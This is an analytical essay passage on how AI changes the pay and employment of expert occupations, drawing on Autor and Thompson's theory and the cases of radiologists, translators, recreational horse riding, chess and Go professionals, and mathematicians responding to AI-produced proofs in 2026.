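A task can be expert work in one occupation and not in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant. Similarly, using AI to translate a letter saves a bilingual lawyer an hour but takes paid work away from a translator.

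To test the theory, Autor and Thompson compared official American descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to match tasks by meaning and identify which ones each occupation had kept, lost or gained. Their word-based measure of expertise relies largely on rarity ("luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color"), and it produces some odd errors. "Mop" looks like an expert word because it seldom appears in print, while a physicist's task of devising procedures for testing materials gets a low score. Autor and Thompson corrected some of these errors with a list of words familiar to ten-year-olds.

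The table gives their main estimates. Each row holds the other kind of change constant, and the changes in pay and employment are relative to other occupations. Expertise is measured in standard deviations, which show how much expertise varies across occupations. A tenth of a standard deviation is about a thirteenth of the gap between proofreaders and electricians.

| Change in the occupation | Hourly pay | Employment |
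|---|---|---|
| Required expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

By these estimates, when an occupation becomes more expert, its employment falls by more than its pay rises. The workers who stay earn more, but the occupation's total pay falls by about 3 per cent. When an occupation simply loses tasks, both pay and employment tend to fall.

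The results for pay are stronger than those for employment. In a further test, Autor and Thompson estimated how the loss of routine tasks would have changed the expertise each occupation needed. Their estimates predicted pay well, but predicted employment only after they left out four occupations that had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators. They acknowledge that these cases conflict with their model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines can't do. Another possible reason they give for why employment fell in occupations that became more expert is that customers already had as much of the product as they wanted.

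Some early evidence from the AI period supports this. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job advertisements in 39 countries, which found that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

### Applying the theory to both occupations

Autor and Thompson's theory would predict radiologists' high pay if AI took over measuring and sorting and left them the difficult diagnoses. But the rise in scans could have produced high pay without AI, and Langlotz's remark suggests that some tools have added work. The theory on its own also predicts fewer workers when a job becomes more expert, so the growth in the number of radiologists must have another cause. The evidence from radiologists is therefore consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it.

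If AI took over diagnosis itself, Autor and Thompson would expect doctors' pay to fall. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants could take on more of the work and earn more, and rural patients might no longer have to wait for a specialist. Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist. Licensing could therefore keep radiologists' pay high for some time after their skill stopped being scarce.

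Translators seem to have gone through both kinds of automation. Mindplex reports that their pay dipped after Google Translate appeared, then recovered as they moved to complex work that it couldn't do. In this they resembled the accounting clerks, who lost simple tasks and kept the hard ones. Newer systems can also draft complex texts, which puts translators closer to the inventory clerks, who lost their expert tasks and saw their pay fall.

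But employment of inventory clerks grew, while translators have lost both pay and jobs. A likely reason is that AI took over so much of the work that easier entry could not make up for the loss. The second row of Autor and Thompson's table, read in reverse, describes this combination. Another reason is that translators have few legal protections. Courts and government offices may insist on a certified translator, but a company can publish a machine translation of its website without asking anyone.

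Asano suggests that translators sell a wider service. She argues that a foreign company entering Japan wants customers there, so a translator could offer to handle its communication with the Japanese market instead of charging by the word. This would give translators a bundle of tasks more like a radiologist's. It could work for those who know an industry well, though she cites a survey in which only 11 per cent of translators mentioned a specialism when introducing themselves. Far fewer companies may also want such a service than once needed a text translated.

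### If AI does the whole job

Some of this evidence is of little use for predicting the effects of more capable systems. Frey and Llanos-Paredes mostly studied the period before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so their estimate mainly reflects a weaker technology. Autor and Thompson's data end in 2018, and their theory assumes that people keep part of every job. If AI does all of a job, the distinction between expert and simple tasks is no longer relevant to pay, and telephone operators are a better comparison than either group of clerks.

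Radiologists could lose much of their work well before that point. If regulators let AI report on its own whenever it finds a scan normal, and this covered 60% of scans, radiologists would read the other 40%. The number of scans would then have to grow 2.5-fold to keep them all as busy as before. Those who remained would have the hardest cases and might earn more than ever. For a while, high average pay could hide that hospitals had almost stopped hiring.

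The strongest protection would then be the rule that a doctor has to sign the report. Patients might support it as long as doctors catch errors that AI misses. If studies showed that overruling the AI made reports worse on average, the rule would be harder to defend, and insurers might begin to prefer the AI.

Displaced specialists may not be able to move into the new work. Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists will become AI researchers if AI surpasses their diagnostic skill. An experienced radiologist at least has a medical degree and probably savings, while a freelance translator may have no comparable qualification and no savings.

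The failure of Hinton's forecast is limited comfort to a student choosing a career now. Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes about thirteen years from the start of college, so someone who begins in 2026 would qualify around 2039. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in recognisable jobs in 2030, but less certain about 2040.

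## Horse riding and chess: skills that survive as recreation

Even if AI takes over an entire occupation, people may keep doing the work because they enjoy it. Horse riding survived the car this way, and Schreiber expects the routine parts of mathematics to survive AI as a pastime. In his July 2026 note, he writes that the steam engine ruined people who cared only about the horse part of horse carriages, but gave an enormous boost to anyone who cared about transport. He adds that the physicist Richard Feynman loved showing off his mental arithmetic, yet we don't regret that the pocket calculator made that skill obsolete. He expects AI to similarly free mathematicians from routine work and so speed up progress in mathematics.

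This resembles Levitt's advice to whip makers and has a similar weakness. Transport did get its boost, but a coachman who cared deeply about it still needed someone to hire him. Schreiber assumes that mathematicians will be the ones using the new tool, since a power drill doesn't build a garage by itself. He also observed that AI was solving conjectures he had never heard of, while the deep structural problems remained open. That is less reassuring now that AI has proved long-standing conjectures.

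### Who pays for horses now

The United States had 6.65 million horses in 2023, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*. That is about one for every 50 people, compared with one horse or mule for every four people in 1920. The number has recovered since about 1960, when farms had 3 million horses and mules, but the recovery is smaller than it looks because the older figure leaves out animals kept off farms. More recently the number has fallen, from 9.2 million in a 2005 study to 7.2 million in 2017 and 6.65 million in 2023.

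Most of these horses are kept for pleasure or sport. The table combines national figures from US Equestrian's *Most comprehensive horse study ever* with more recent ones from the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024).

| Main use | United States, 2005 | Maryland, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Recreation | 3,906,923 | 43,049 |
| Shows and competitions | 2,718,954 | 14,357 |
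| Racing | 844,531 | 23,559 |
| Traditional work | included in "other" | 3,133 |
| Other | 1,752,439 | 8,651 |

In a survey of Maryland's horses, only about 3 per cent did traditional work such as ranching. The survey probably missed horses that belong to Amish families, and the state's mix of horse uses isn't typical because it has a large racing industry.

The American Horse Council, which represents the horse industry and counts generously, credits horses with 2.2 million jobs. According to Equus' *AHC releases results of 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study*, the total includes indirect jobs held by people such as truck drivers, chemists and journalists. An earlier study, summarised in McGlenn's *Economic Impact of Horse Industry in United States*, found 988,394 direct jobs. In the 2023 figures, racing, competition and recreation together support about 1.45 million jobs, compared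 with 86,000 for traditional work.

A million direct jobs is a lot for a pastime. These workers breed, train, feed and treat horses, or run races and shows, mostly for customers who ride or watch for pleasure. Few are paid to move passengers or goods. Another 2 million people volunteer.

Most owners today pay to enjoy a horse instead of earning money from it. In the Maryland study, owners who belonged to horse associations spent about $10,000 a year on running costs for each recreational horse, and other owners spent about $1,650. A third of the owners surveyed had household incomes of at least $150,000, compared with 19 per cent of all households.

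In Schreiber's comparison, the recreational mathematician is like the rider, who is usually the customer. Other people might earn a living by teaching the mathematician or organising events for her. But her hobby would probably support far fewer jobs than riding does, because a horse needs food, shelter and a vet, while she can manage with paper and perhaps a subscription to an AI service.

Demand for a pastime can also fall without any new machine. Yearly registrations across eleven American horse breeds fell by 55 per cent between 2001 and 2022, and the American Horse Council Foundation attributes part of the drop to the recession that began in 2007.

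### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go are more encouraging examples because some people still earn a living from the skill itself. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one.

Chess and Go have both become more popular since machines surpassed human players, according to *AI and the long game*, a summary of a 2026 article in Nature Machine Intelligence. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, says the same of Go in Korea, though he was writing for Google's own blog. Chess also gained from online streaming and from people staying at home during the pandemic. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that stronger machines make a game more popular, though it is good evidence that they don't cause people to abandon it.

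Prize money survived too, though it hasn't clearly grown. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in the 1990 world championship. The 2024 championship offered $2.5 million, about a third as much after inflation. These are only two matches, and the purse depends heavily on who sponsors the match.

Teams of people and computers did less well. After his defeat, Kasparov promoted chess in which players could consult a computer during the game, and he played the first such match in 1998. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that also attracted grandmasters with their own computers. Many people took the win as a model for other kinds of work.

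But chess programs kept improving, and a person who overrules a much stronger program usually makes the move worse. Correspondence chess still allows computer help, and nearly all games between its leading players now end in draws. Pairing a person with a program was valuable only while people could see things that the program missed. The teams of radiologists and AI that Hinton now expects could lose their value in the same way.

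### What Go players learned and lost

Professional Go players seem to have learned a great deal from Go programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and players got access to other strong programs in 2017.

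Players also became better at finding new moves. Before these programs appeared, a move that took the game into a sequence nobody had played before scored 0.61 points lower than a familiar move on the researchers' index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points.

The players' improvement does not seem to come only from memorising the program's moves. The moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21.

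The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game. A commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* argues that play hasn't improved in the later moves, which decide many games. So there is strong evidence that professionals have improved in the opening, but much less evidence for the rest of the game.

Lee thinks the best players have improved enormously. He described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, now the world's top player, as the difference between heaven and earth, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026). In July 2026 Shin lost the first game of a series against KataGo and won the next two (Segye Ilbo, 2026). According to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), he had a two-stone head start in the first of those wins. People have therefore not caught up with the program. Shin said he had narrowed the gap rather than beaten AI (Busan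 Ilbo, 2026).

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career. He explained that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He also no longer enjoyed playing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. In an interview quoted in the forum post *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), he said he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

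Lee could have gone on competing for prizes, since no tournament had replaced him with a program, but he had lost his reason to do the work. 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, reports that AI had changed what it meant to be a Go professional, and that Lee had thought of himself as helping to advance the game. Other players have adapted. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train with AI every day. Lee, too, seems to have accepted the change. He became a university professor, and in 2026 he called the AlphaGo match an incredible stroke of luck, according to Asia Business Daily.

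### Why a stronger machine doesn't end a contest

A car can outrun any sprinter, but people still pay to watch the hundred metres because they want to see a contest between people. They watch human chess players for the same reason, although computers play better. Most customers of expert labour want the result instead. A person waiting for a parcel doesn't care whether a horse or a van brings it, and a patient would rather have a cure that a machine discovered than no cure at all.

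Contests between people also need rules that exclude machines. A comment under *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* argues that posing as a human opponent while playing a program's moves is dishonest, because anyone who wants to play a program can easily do so. Another comment reports that chess websites detect and punish this cheating much more effectively than Go sites do.

Even a popular contest supports few professionals. Spectators around the world can all watch the same final, so they have little reason to pay to see the player ranked 500th. That player can still earn money by teaching, but only if people want to learn the game.

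Before AlphaGo, leading Go players competed and also discovered better ways to play. AI has taken over much of the discovery, but the players still compete. Research mathematicians are in a weaker position because discovery is a much larger part of their job.

Mathematics is also harder than chess to turn into a sport, because nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that AI has already proved, whereas chess players can always start a new game. The International Mathematical Olympiad is probably the closest thing mathematics has to a sport, and its organisers already know the answers. Its competitors are school students, who don't make a living from it.

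### Could mathematicians live like pianists?

Some mathematicians expect their profession to survive in another form. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that a colleague of Ronen Eldan, a mathematician who had moved to OpenAI, predicted to him that mathematicians would be like today's pianists, who mostly don't play their own compositions but still draw an audience. By this analogy, AI would produce the proofs and mathematicians would perform them, presumably by explaining them well.

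Mark Kisin, a Harvard mathematician, compares the future of his field to an English department, whose staff mostly write about literature rather than produce it. He thinks mathematicians could study AI's proofs and teach them in seminars, perhaps in 10 years or perhaps in 100.

Both comparisons describe work that people could do and might enjoy. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Quanta that he mostly wants to understand what is true in mathematics and why, and that he would happily learn a major proof from a language model. Even if he could keep learning mathematics that way, someone would still have to pay his salary.

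As an invented example of what this would take, suppose that each mathematician costs $100,000 a year and the aim is to support 10,000 of them from a single source.

| Source of income | For one mathematician | For 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience members who pay $20 a year | 5,000 subscriptions | 50 million subscriptions |
| Students who pay $1,000 for a course | 100 course places a year | 1 million course places a year |
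| An endowment that pays out 4 per cent a year | $2.5 million | $25 billion |

A few gifted speakers could each find 5,000 subscribers, but 10,000 mathematicians almost certainly couldn't. People can enjoy a piano recital without being able to read music, whereas most research proofs mean nothing to people without years of training. Mathematicians would also have to compete with AI systems that can explain the same proof to each listener at the right level, for almost nothing.

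Rich donors could provide $25 billion, and mathematics is cheap to fund. But they might prefer to support a few famous people, and historians, physicists and biologists could soon ask for the same help. Collas (2026), a mathematician, asks whether anyone will keep funding the "journey" that leads to shared understanding. He argues that institutions have never known how to put a price on it.

Teaching is the most realistic of the three, because universities already pay many mathematicians to teach. But many students take mathematics because they need it for engineering, finance or computing. If AI does more of that work, or teaches the subject well enough by itself, universities may need fewer lecturers. English departments also depend on student numbers.

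Mathematicians would probably go on doing mathematics even if all this money disappeared. According to Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the celebrated mathematician Pierre Deligne chose research when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Retired mathematicians and amateurs with a free evening can still play. But a young person without savings also needs to earn a living, and may never spend the years it takes to become good at mathematics if nobody will pay for those years.

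## Mathematicians in 2026: results and understanding

Mathematicians had to face these questions sooner than most of them expected. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. By September 2026 they were solving major open problems on their own, and he expected the trend to continue for another year.

### From ten lemmas to the Riemann hypothesis

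In February 2026 a group of well-known mathematicians gave AI systems a test called First Proof, made up of ten lemmas from their own research. Lemmas are small technical results used to prove larger theorems. Panidapu reports in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that AI solved between six and eight of them. The number is imprecise because nobody officially graded the answers. Someone also had to pick the good solutions out of a great deal of rubbish.

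On 1 August OpenAI published ten advances on long-standing problems. It estimated that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 at its list prices. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, hadn't necessarily expected one of these problems to be solved in his lifetime, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He also noted that almost all of AI's most celebrated results had been counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture by giving a case where it fails.

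OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids, and announced the result on 8 September. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million in 2000. OpenAI wrote its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 6 October it released another 377 results, most of which had taken a single prompt, according to the Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

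The Riemann hypothesis took much more human effort. It dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes the 20 November announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he had found a proof while "working with Claude". Alpöge had guided the model for months. He released a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

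The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked Alpöge's code within a day. Specialists had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched the statement in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written in different languages, then tested the proof itself.

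These checks are excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but nobody can learn from them why it is true. On the day of the announcement, Chu (2026) wrote in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* that in some sense nothing had changed, because people were still fairly sure of the hypothesis and still didn't know how to prove it. This understates the change, since a checked proof is far stronger evidence than a shared belief, but she is right about the lack of understanding.

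On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have far more terms, but shortcuts let a computer find the determinant quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut if the computer can only add and multiply. This is the algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the still unproved claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

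Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, and that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Mathematicians usually work through a proof before it is checked in Lean, but Lean had checked Anthropic's proof before any mathematician had worked through all of it.

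The table compares the November proofs, with the release times and OpenAI's line count from 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

| | Riemann hypothesis | VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | VP ≠ VNP (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 20 November | 23 November | 3 hours 47 minutes after Anthropic's |
| Lines of Lean | 17 million | 73,000 | 440,000 |
| Written version | Over 250,000 pages, not released | 70-page paper | Paper |

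A specialist who read 20 pages a day would finish the 70-page paper in four days. At 250 working days a year, she would need 50 years to read the written version of the Riemann proof. Somebody will probably find a much shorter version, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

新智元 also cites the logician Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Gödel imagined a machine that could find a proof of length n in only about n or n² steps, and said it could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. It is still unknown whether such a machine is possible, because P versus NP is still open. AI has begun to take over this work anyway, because it can find many important proofs even though it cannot find every proof quickly.

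### The medallists' declaration

Gödel wrote only of yes-or-no questions, and many mathematicians think their work has always involved more than answering them. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the AI companies' race to solve famous problems. Tao, who signed it, reproduces the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Mathematicians had already called for action on AI in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed.

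The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that famous problems were useful because solving one was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then study, present and simplify those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. After decades or centuries, some of the ideas became tools that everyone uses. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and the medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

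They say that companies often rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, separating out the new methods or crediting the earlier work they used. In their view, an idea that AI produces never becomes fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop it.

They are less clear about why a flood of answers would do damage, since mathematicians could ignore most of it. The most likely reason is that mathematicians have limited time and lose interest in a problem once somebody has solved it. If one specialist needed two months to understand and rewrite each of OpenAI's October results, the whole set would take about 63 years of work. Specialists who did this would have less time for their own ideas, while others might find that AI had already solved the problem they were working on.

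The view that understanding is the real goal is much older than these results, so the medallists didn't invent this goal because a machine had beaten them at the old one. Collas quotes William Thurston, the 1982 Fields medallist, who wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding." Thurston compared counting theorems to the mistake of printing out the first 10,000 primes.

### Two products that came together

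Theorems and understanding used to be what economists call joint products, like the wool and mutton a farmer gets from the same sheep. If a factory made perfect wool for almost nothing, farmers would keep fewer sheep and mutton would become scarcer. AI can now supply theorems without the understanding. Understanding could therefore become scarcer too, even though people want it as much as before.

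Some invented numbers show what this claim depends on. Suppose proving a theorem takes $100,000 of a mathematician's time. The theorem is worth $80,000, and the understanding gained by proving it is worth $50,000. AI can prove the same theorem for $1,000, and for another $30,000 mathematicians can study the AI's proof until they understand it as well as if they had found it themselves.

| | Cost | Value of theorem | Value of understanding | Net gain |
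|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician proves it | $100,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| AI proves it and nobody studies the proof | $1,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $79,000 |
| AI proves it and mathematicians study the proof | $31,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $99,000 |

Here the best outcome is for AI to prove the theorem and for people to study it. But if the understanding they gained were worth only $20,000, studying would not be worth its cost, and the outcome in the second row would be best. People as a whole would still be richer than before, but nobody would understand the theorem.

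The medallists' fear is therefore justified if people learn much less from studying a proof than from finding one, or if nobody will pay people to study proofs. It is also justified if understanding is worth so much more than theorems that a small loss of understanding could outweigh a large gain in theorems, though nobody has measured any of these things.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) offers a small piece of evidence that people can learn a lot from their own attempts at a problem, even when they don't solve it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and began by taking differences between cubes, then differences between those differences. He got nowhere with the theorem, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. This is one man's memory from half a century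 ago, and he warns that he has partly reconstructed it.

Institutions have mostly paid for theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis contrasts "official math", which consists of logic and proof, with a "secret math" of intuitions and mental techniques that mathematicians use to find new results. The secret part never became part of the curriculum. A university that wants to pay for understanding by itself would need a way to recognise it.

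A proof also used to be evidence of its author's ability. According to Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, mathematicians will have to separate skills they used to treat as the same thing. He sees journal editors coming to agree that they should judge the mathematics and not how much of it came from AI. That is reasonable for a journal, whose readers want good mathematics, but hiring committees have relied on publications to identify good mathematicians and will need some other evidence.

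### Gans on prizes and Perelman

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton made his forecast about radiologists, thinks the Navier–Stokes solution was a reason to celebrate. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) raises several objections to the medallists' argument, but he accepts that a new technology can end a useful side benefit. For example, he used to find good books in the library next to the ones he was looking for, and people who search online no longer do.

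Mathematicians chose the famous problems and offered $1 million for each solution. They didn't limit the prize to people. Gans says that if they valued the work more than the answer, they could have used the money to pay people to do it. AI companies are used to competing on benchmarks, so it's hardly surprising that they tried to solve these problems too.

Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, largely agrees about the prizes. In *Slow Maths* (2026), she writes that mathematicians watched "amused or even flattered" as a foundation put a dollar prize on a short list of problems. She also regrets that they made heroes of colleagues for their technical skill and number of publications. Mathematicians' own part in this makes it hard for them to complain that the companies broke the rules. But they may still be losing something, because people can choose a bad goal and be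 harmed when someone achieves it.

Gans also points out that nobody wrote a letter of mourning when Grigori Perelman, a famous recluse, solved another of the seven problems in 2002. Mathematicians awarded him a Fields Medal. Gans thinks OpenAI's system and the people who run it are much easier to reach than Perelman.

This is a strong argument against anyone who objects to losing a single problem. But Perelman left a proof that specialists could study, and they worked through it over several years. He also solved one problem, whereas OpenAI released 377 results in a day. The 70-page VP ≠ VNP paper is closer to Perelman's proof than the 17-million-line Riemann proof is, so the same mathematician could reasonably celebrate the first and worry about the second.

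He also argues, less convincingly, that mathematicians had worked on these problems for so long that any benefits of the work should already have appeared. But the most useful benefits can come at the end. Fermat's Last Theorem had been open for more than 350 years when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and his proof still produced methods that number theorists went on to use.

Gans finally asks why people can't work on a solved problem as if it were still open, though he admits that this takes self-control. Gowers's story supports him, because Gowers first tried a case of Fermat's theorem that Leonhard Euler had proved over 200 years earlier. But Gowers didn't know about the proof, and he was a child with no career to think about.

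Mathematicians decide who gets credit in their field, and they usually give little to a researcher who proves a known theorem. *Only Anatevka* (Sussman, 2026) quotes a petition saying that AI results may force people to abandon projects on the same problems, even if their own approach would have brought new insights. Sussman asks, "Forced by whom?" He thinks mathematicians are blaming AI companies for a mismatch between their stated values and their own reward system. If departments rewarded a clear second proof as much as an obscure first one, far fewer people would have to abandon their projects.

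### Nguyen on changing standards

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who researches AI at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. His reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what people count as understanding has kept changing. Geometric constructions gave way to symbols, then to numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups spans thousands of pages and several decades, and no one mathematician can fully absorb it.

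Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, so Nguyen sees a computer-checked AI proof as one more tool to build on. If many people are needed to interpret such a proof, that might even help, because they would have to decide what is worth understanding. If AI solves a celebrated problem easily, he considers that a discovery about the problem.

His examples show that no single person has to understand everything. But specialists understood each part of the classification of finite simple groups, even if nobody could absorb all of it. With the Riemann proof, people might rely for years on parts that no one understands. That would be a bigger change than the earlier ones, though a temporary one if AI learns to explain its proofs well.

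Nguyen also points out that finding longitude at sea once took great skill, and that nobody regrets having satellite navigation instead. The example fits people who only want a result, such as a sailor who wants to know where the ship is or an engineer who wants to know whether an equation has a solution, but not a mathematician who wants to know why.

### Gowers on two kinds of mathematician

Gowers didn't sign the declaration, although he agreed with much of it and believes that mathematics is in a crisis. He thinks that mathematicians lie along a spectrum, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems because they lead to understanding. He worries that the declaration implies that a large share of mathematicians, including himself, have the wrong temperament.

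He had described this difference 25 years earlier in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. In an extract on the University of St Andrews website, he explains that progress in algebraic number theory often comes from combining many existing results, so it helps to know what other people are doing. In graph theory, which studies points joined by lines, a newcomer can grasp the basic object immediately. Many unexplained theorems might therefore do more damage in number theory, where people need to understand one another's results to make progress.

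Gowers is right that the medallists don't speak for all mathematicians, but this doesn't make the loss smaller. Someone who mainly wants to understand can still learn from an AI's proof, as Litt says he would happily do, but someone who wants to be the one who solves the problem loses that chance as soon as AI solves it. Gowers has felt something like this himself. His group in Cambridge tried to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and lost one of its main reasons for existing when language models succeeded without its insights.

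### What mathematicians propose to do

A mathematician named Weinreich makes the most radical proposal, calling for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Departments would set anti-AI policies for students' work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give papers written without it more weight in promotions. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, already avoids AI when he thinks about his own mathematics, but he describes a personal choice rather than a policy for departments. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he compares ideas to children who need years of care.

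The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked for OpenAI, quotes Weinreich's proposal in *Math after AI* and rejects it. He asks whether an AI-free paper could cite results that others had found with AI. If so, the rule would protect less than it seems to, and if not, AI-free mathematicians would lose access to a growing part of their subject. Barak also thinks that nobody who cares about applications can refuse to use AI's discoveries. Weinreich's policy might still suit a few departments that treat mathematics as an art, but it would be a poor rule for the whole field.

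Barak wants people to keep doing research out of curiosity. He points out that it's very hard to predict which mathematics will be useful. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and expected this to remain true for many years. Number theory later made modern encryption possible, and satellite navigation depends on relativity. Barak therefore thinks it would be unwise to replace human researchers with AI soon, because it could take decades to find out whether the replacement worked.

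He also expects people to keep up with AI's results if they are legible, meaning that people can follow them. Teachers already fit centuries of physics into an undergraduate course by using more abstract ideas, and he thinks AI will be able to compress its findings in the same way. People might then skip some steps of a proof, just as nobody checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly. This is plausible, but AI companies will need a reason to produce good explanations, since explaining a solution clearly two years later probably gets them far fewer headlines than solving a famous problem.

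Barak notes that mathematicians have earned their living in other ways before. Archimedes advised a king, Pierre de Fermat worked in the law, and sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels, which led them to keep their methods secret. Paid careers in pure research are fairly recent. Mathematics survived without them, which is reassuring, but most of the earlier arrangements supported very few people.

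Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks mathematicians spend too much time predicting what will happen to them and too little deciding what they want. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he says a difficult proof used to settle most questions about the importance of the work. He argues that now that machines can produce many valid proofs, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions are worth asking and what counts as good research. He says AI can help them explore but can't decide what matters to people.

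Braverman argues that it is mathematicians' job to revise how they value results, though outsiders may accuse them of moving the goalposts. No one would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold the day somebody invented a way to make it. Similarly, mathematicians can value a proof less when it becomes easy to produce and still value the human work of understanding it.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, had called for this kind of change. He found it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thought the 25 medallists had wasted a good opportunity to demand new rewards, and that it was naive to be surprised that companies have commercial goals. According to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026), Tao appeared in an OpenAI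 promotional video only months before he signed, though he has since become much more worried.

### Money and prestige

Braverman thinks the claim that research mathematics is finished combines two complaints, one that society wastes money by supporting mathematicians and the other about prestige. He answers the first by pointing out how few people it concerns. The United States has about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, roughly twice its number of general managers in paper wholesaling. If each cost $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total would be $1.6 billion, or about $5 per American. That is a small price for even a modest chance of another discovery like the ones Hardy failed to foresee, but the spending is justified only if it buys something that AI can't provide for less.

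A profession can lose prestige and still be worth funding. People admired mathematicians partly for solving problems that hardly anyone else could, and that reason is now much weaker. Noah Smith, an economics writer, suggests in *The end of the age of heroes* that heroic individual achievement was always a bit of an illusion, because most achievements depend on many other people. If he's right, some of the credit mathematicians are losing belonged to others. The loss could still matter if it discourages talented students.

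In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), a doctoral student describes being heartbroken about leaving academic research. The student was leaving because they believed the profession was turning into "something I did not sign up for", not because of job security or AI's superior ability, so even full funding and undiminished prestige would not have changed the decision.

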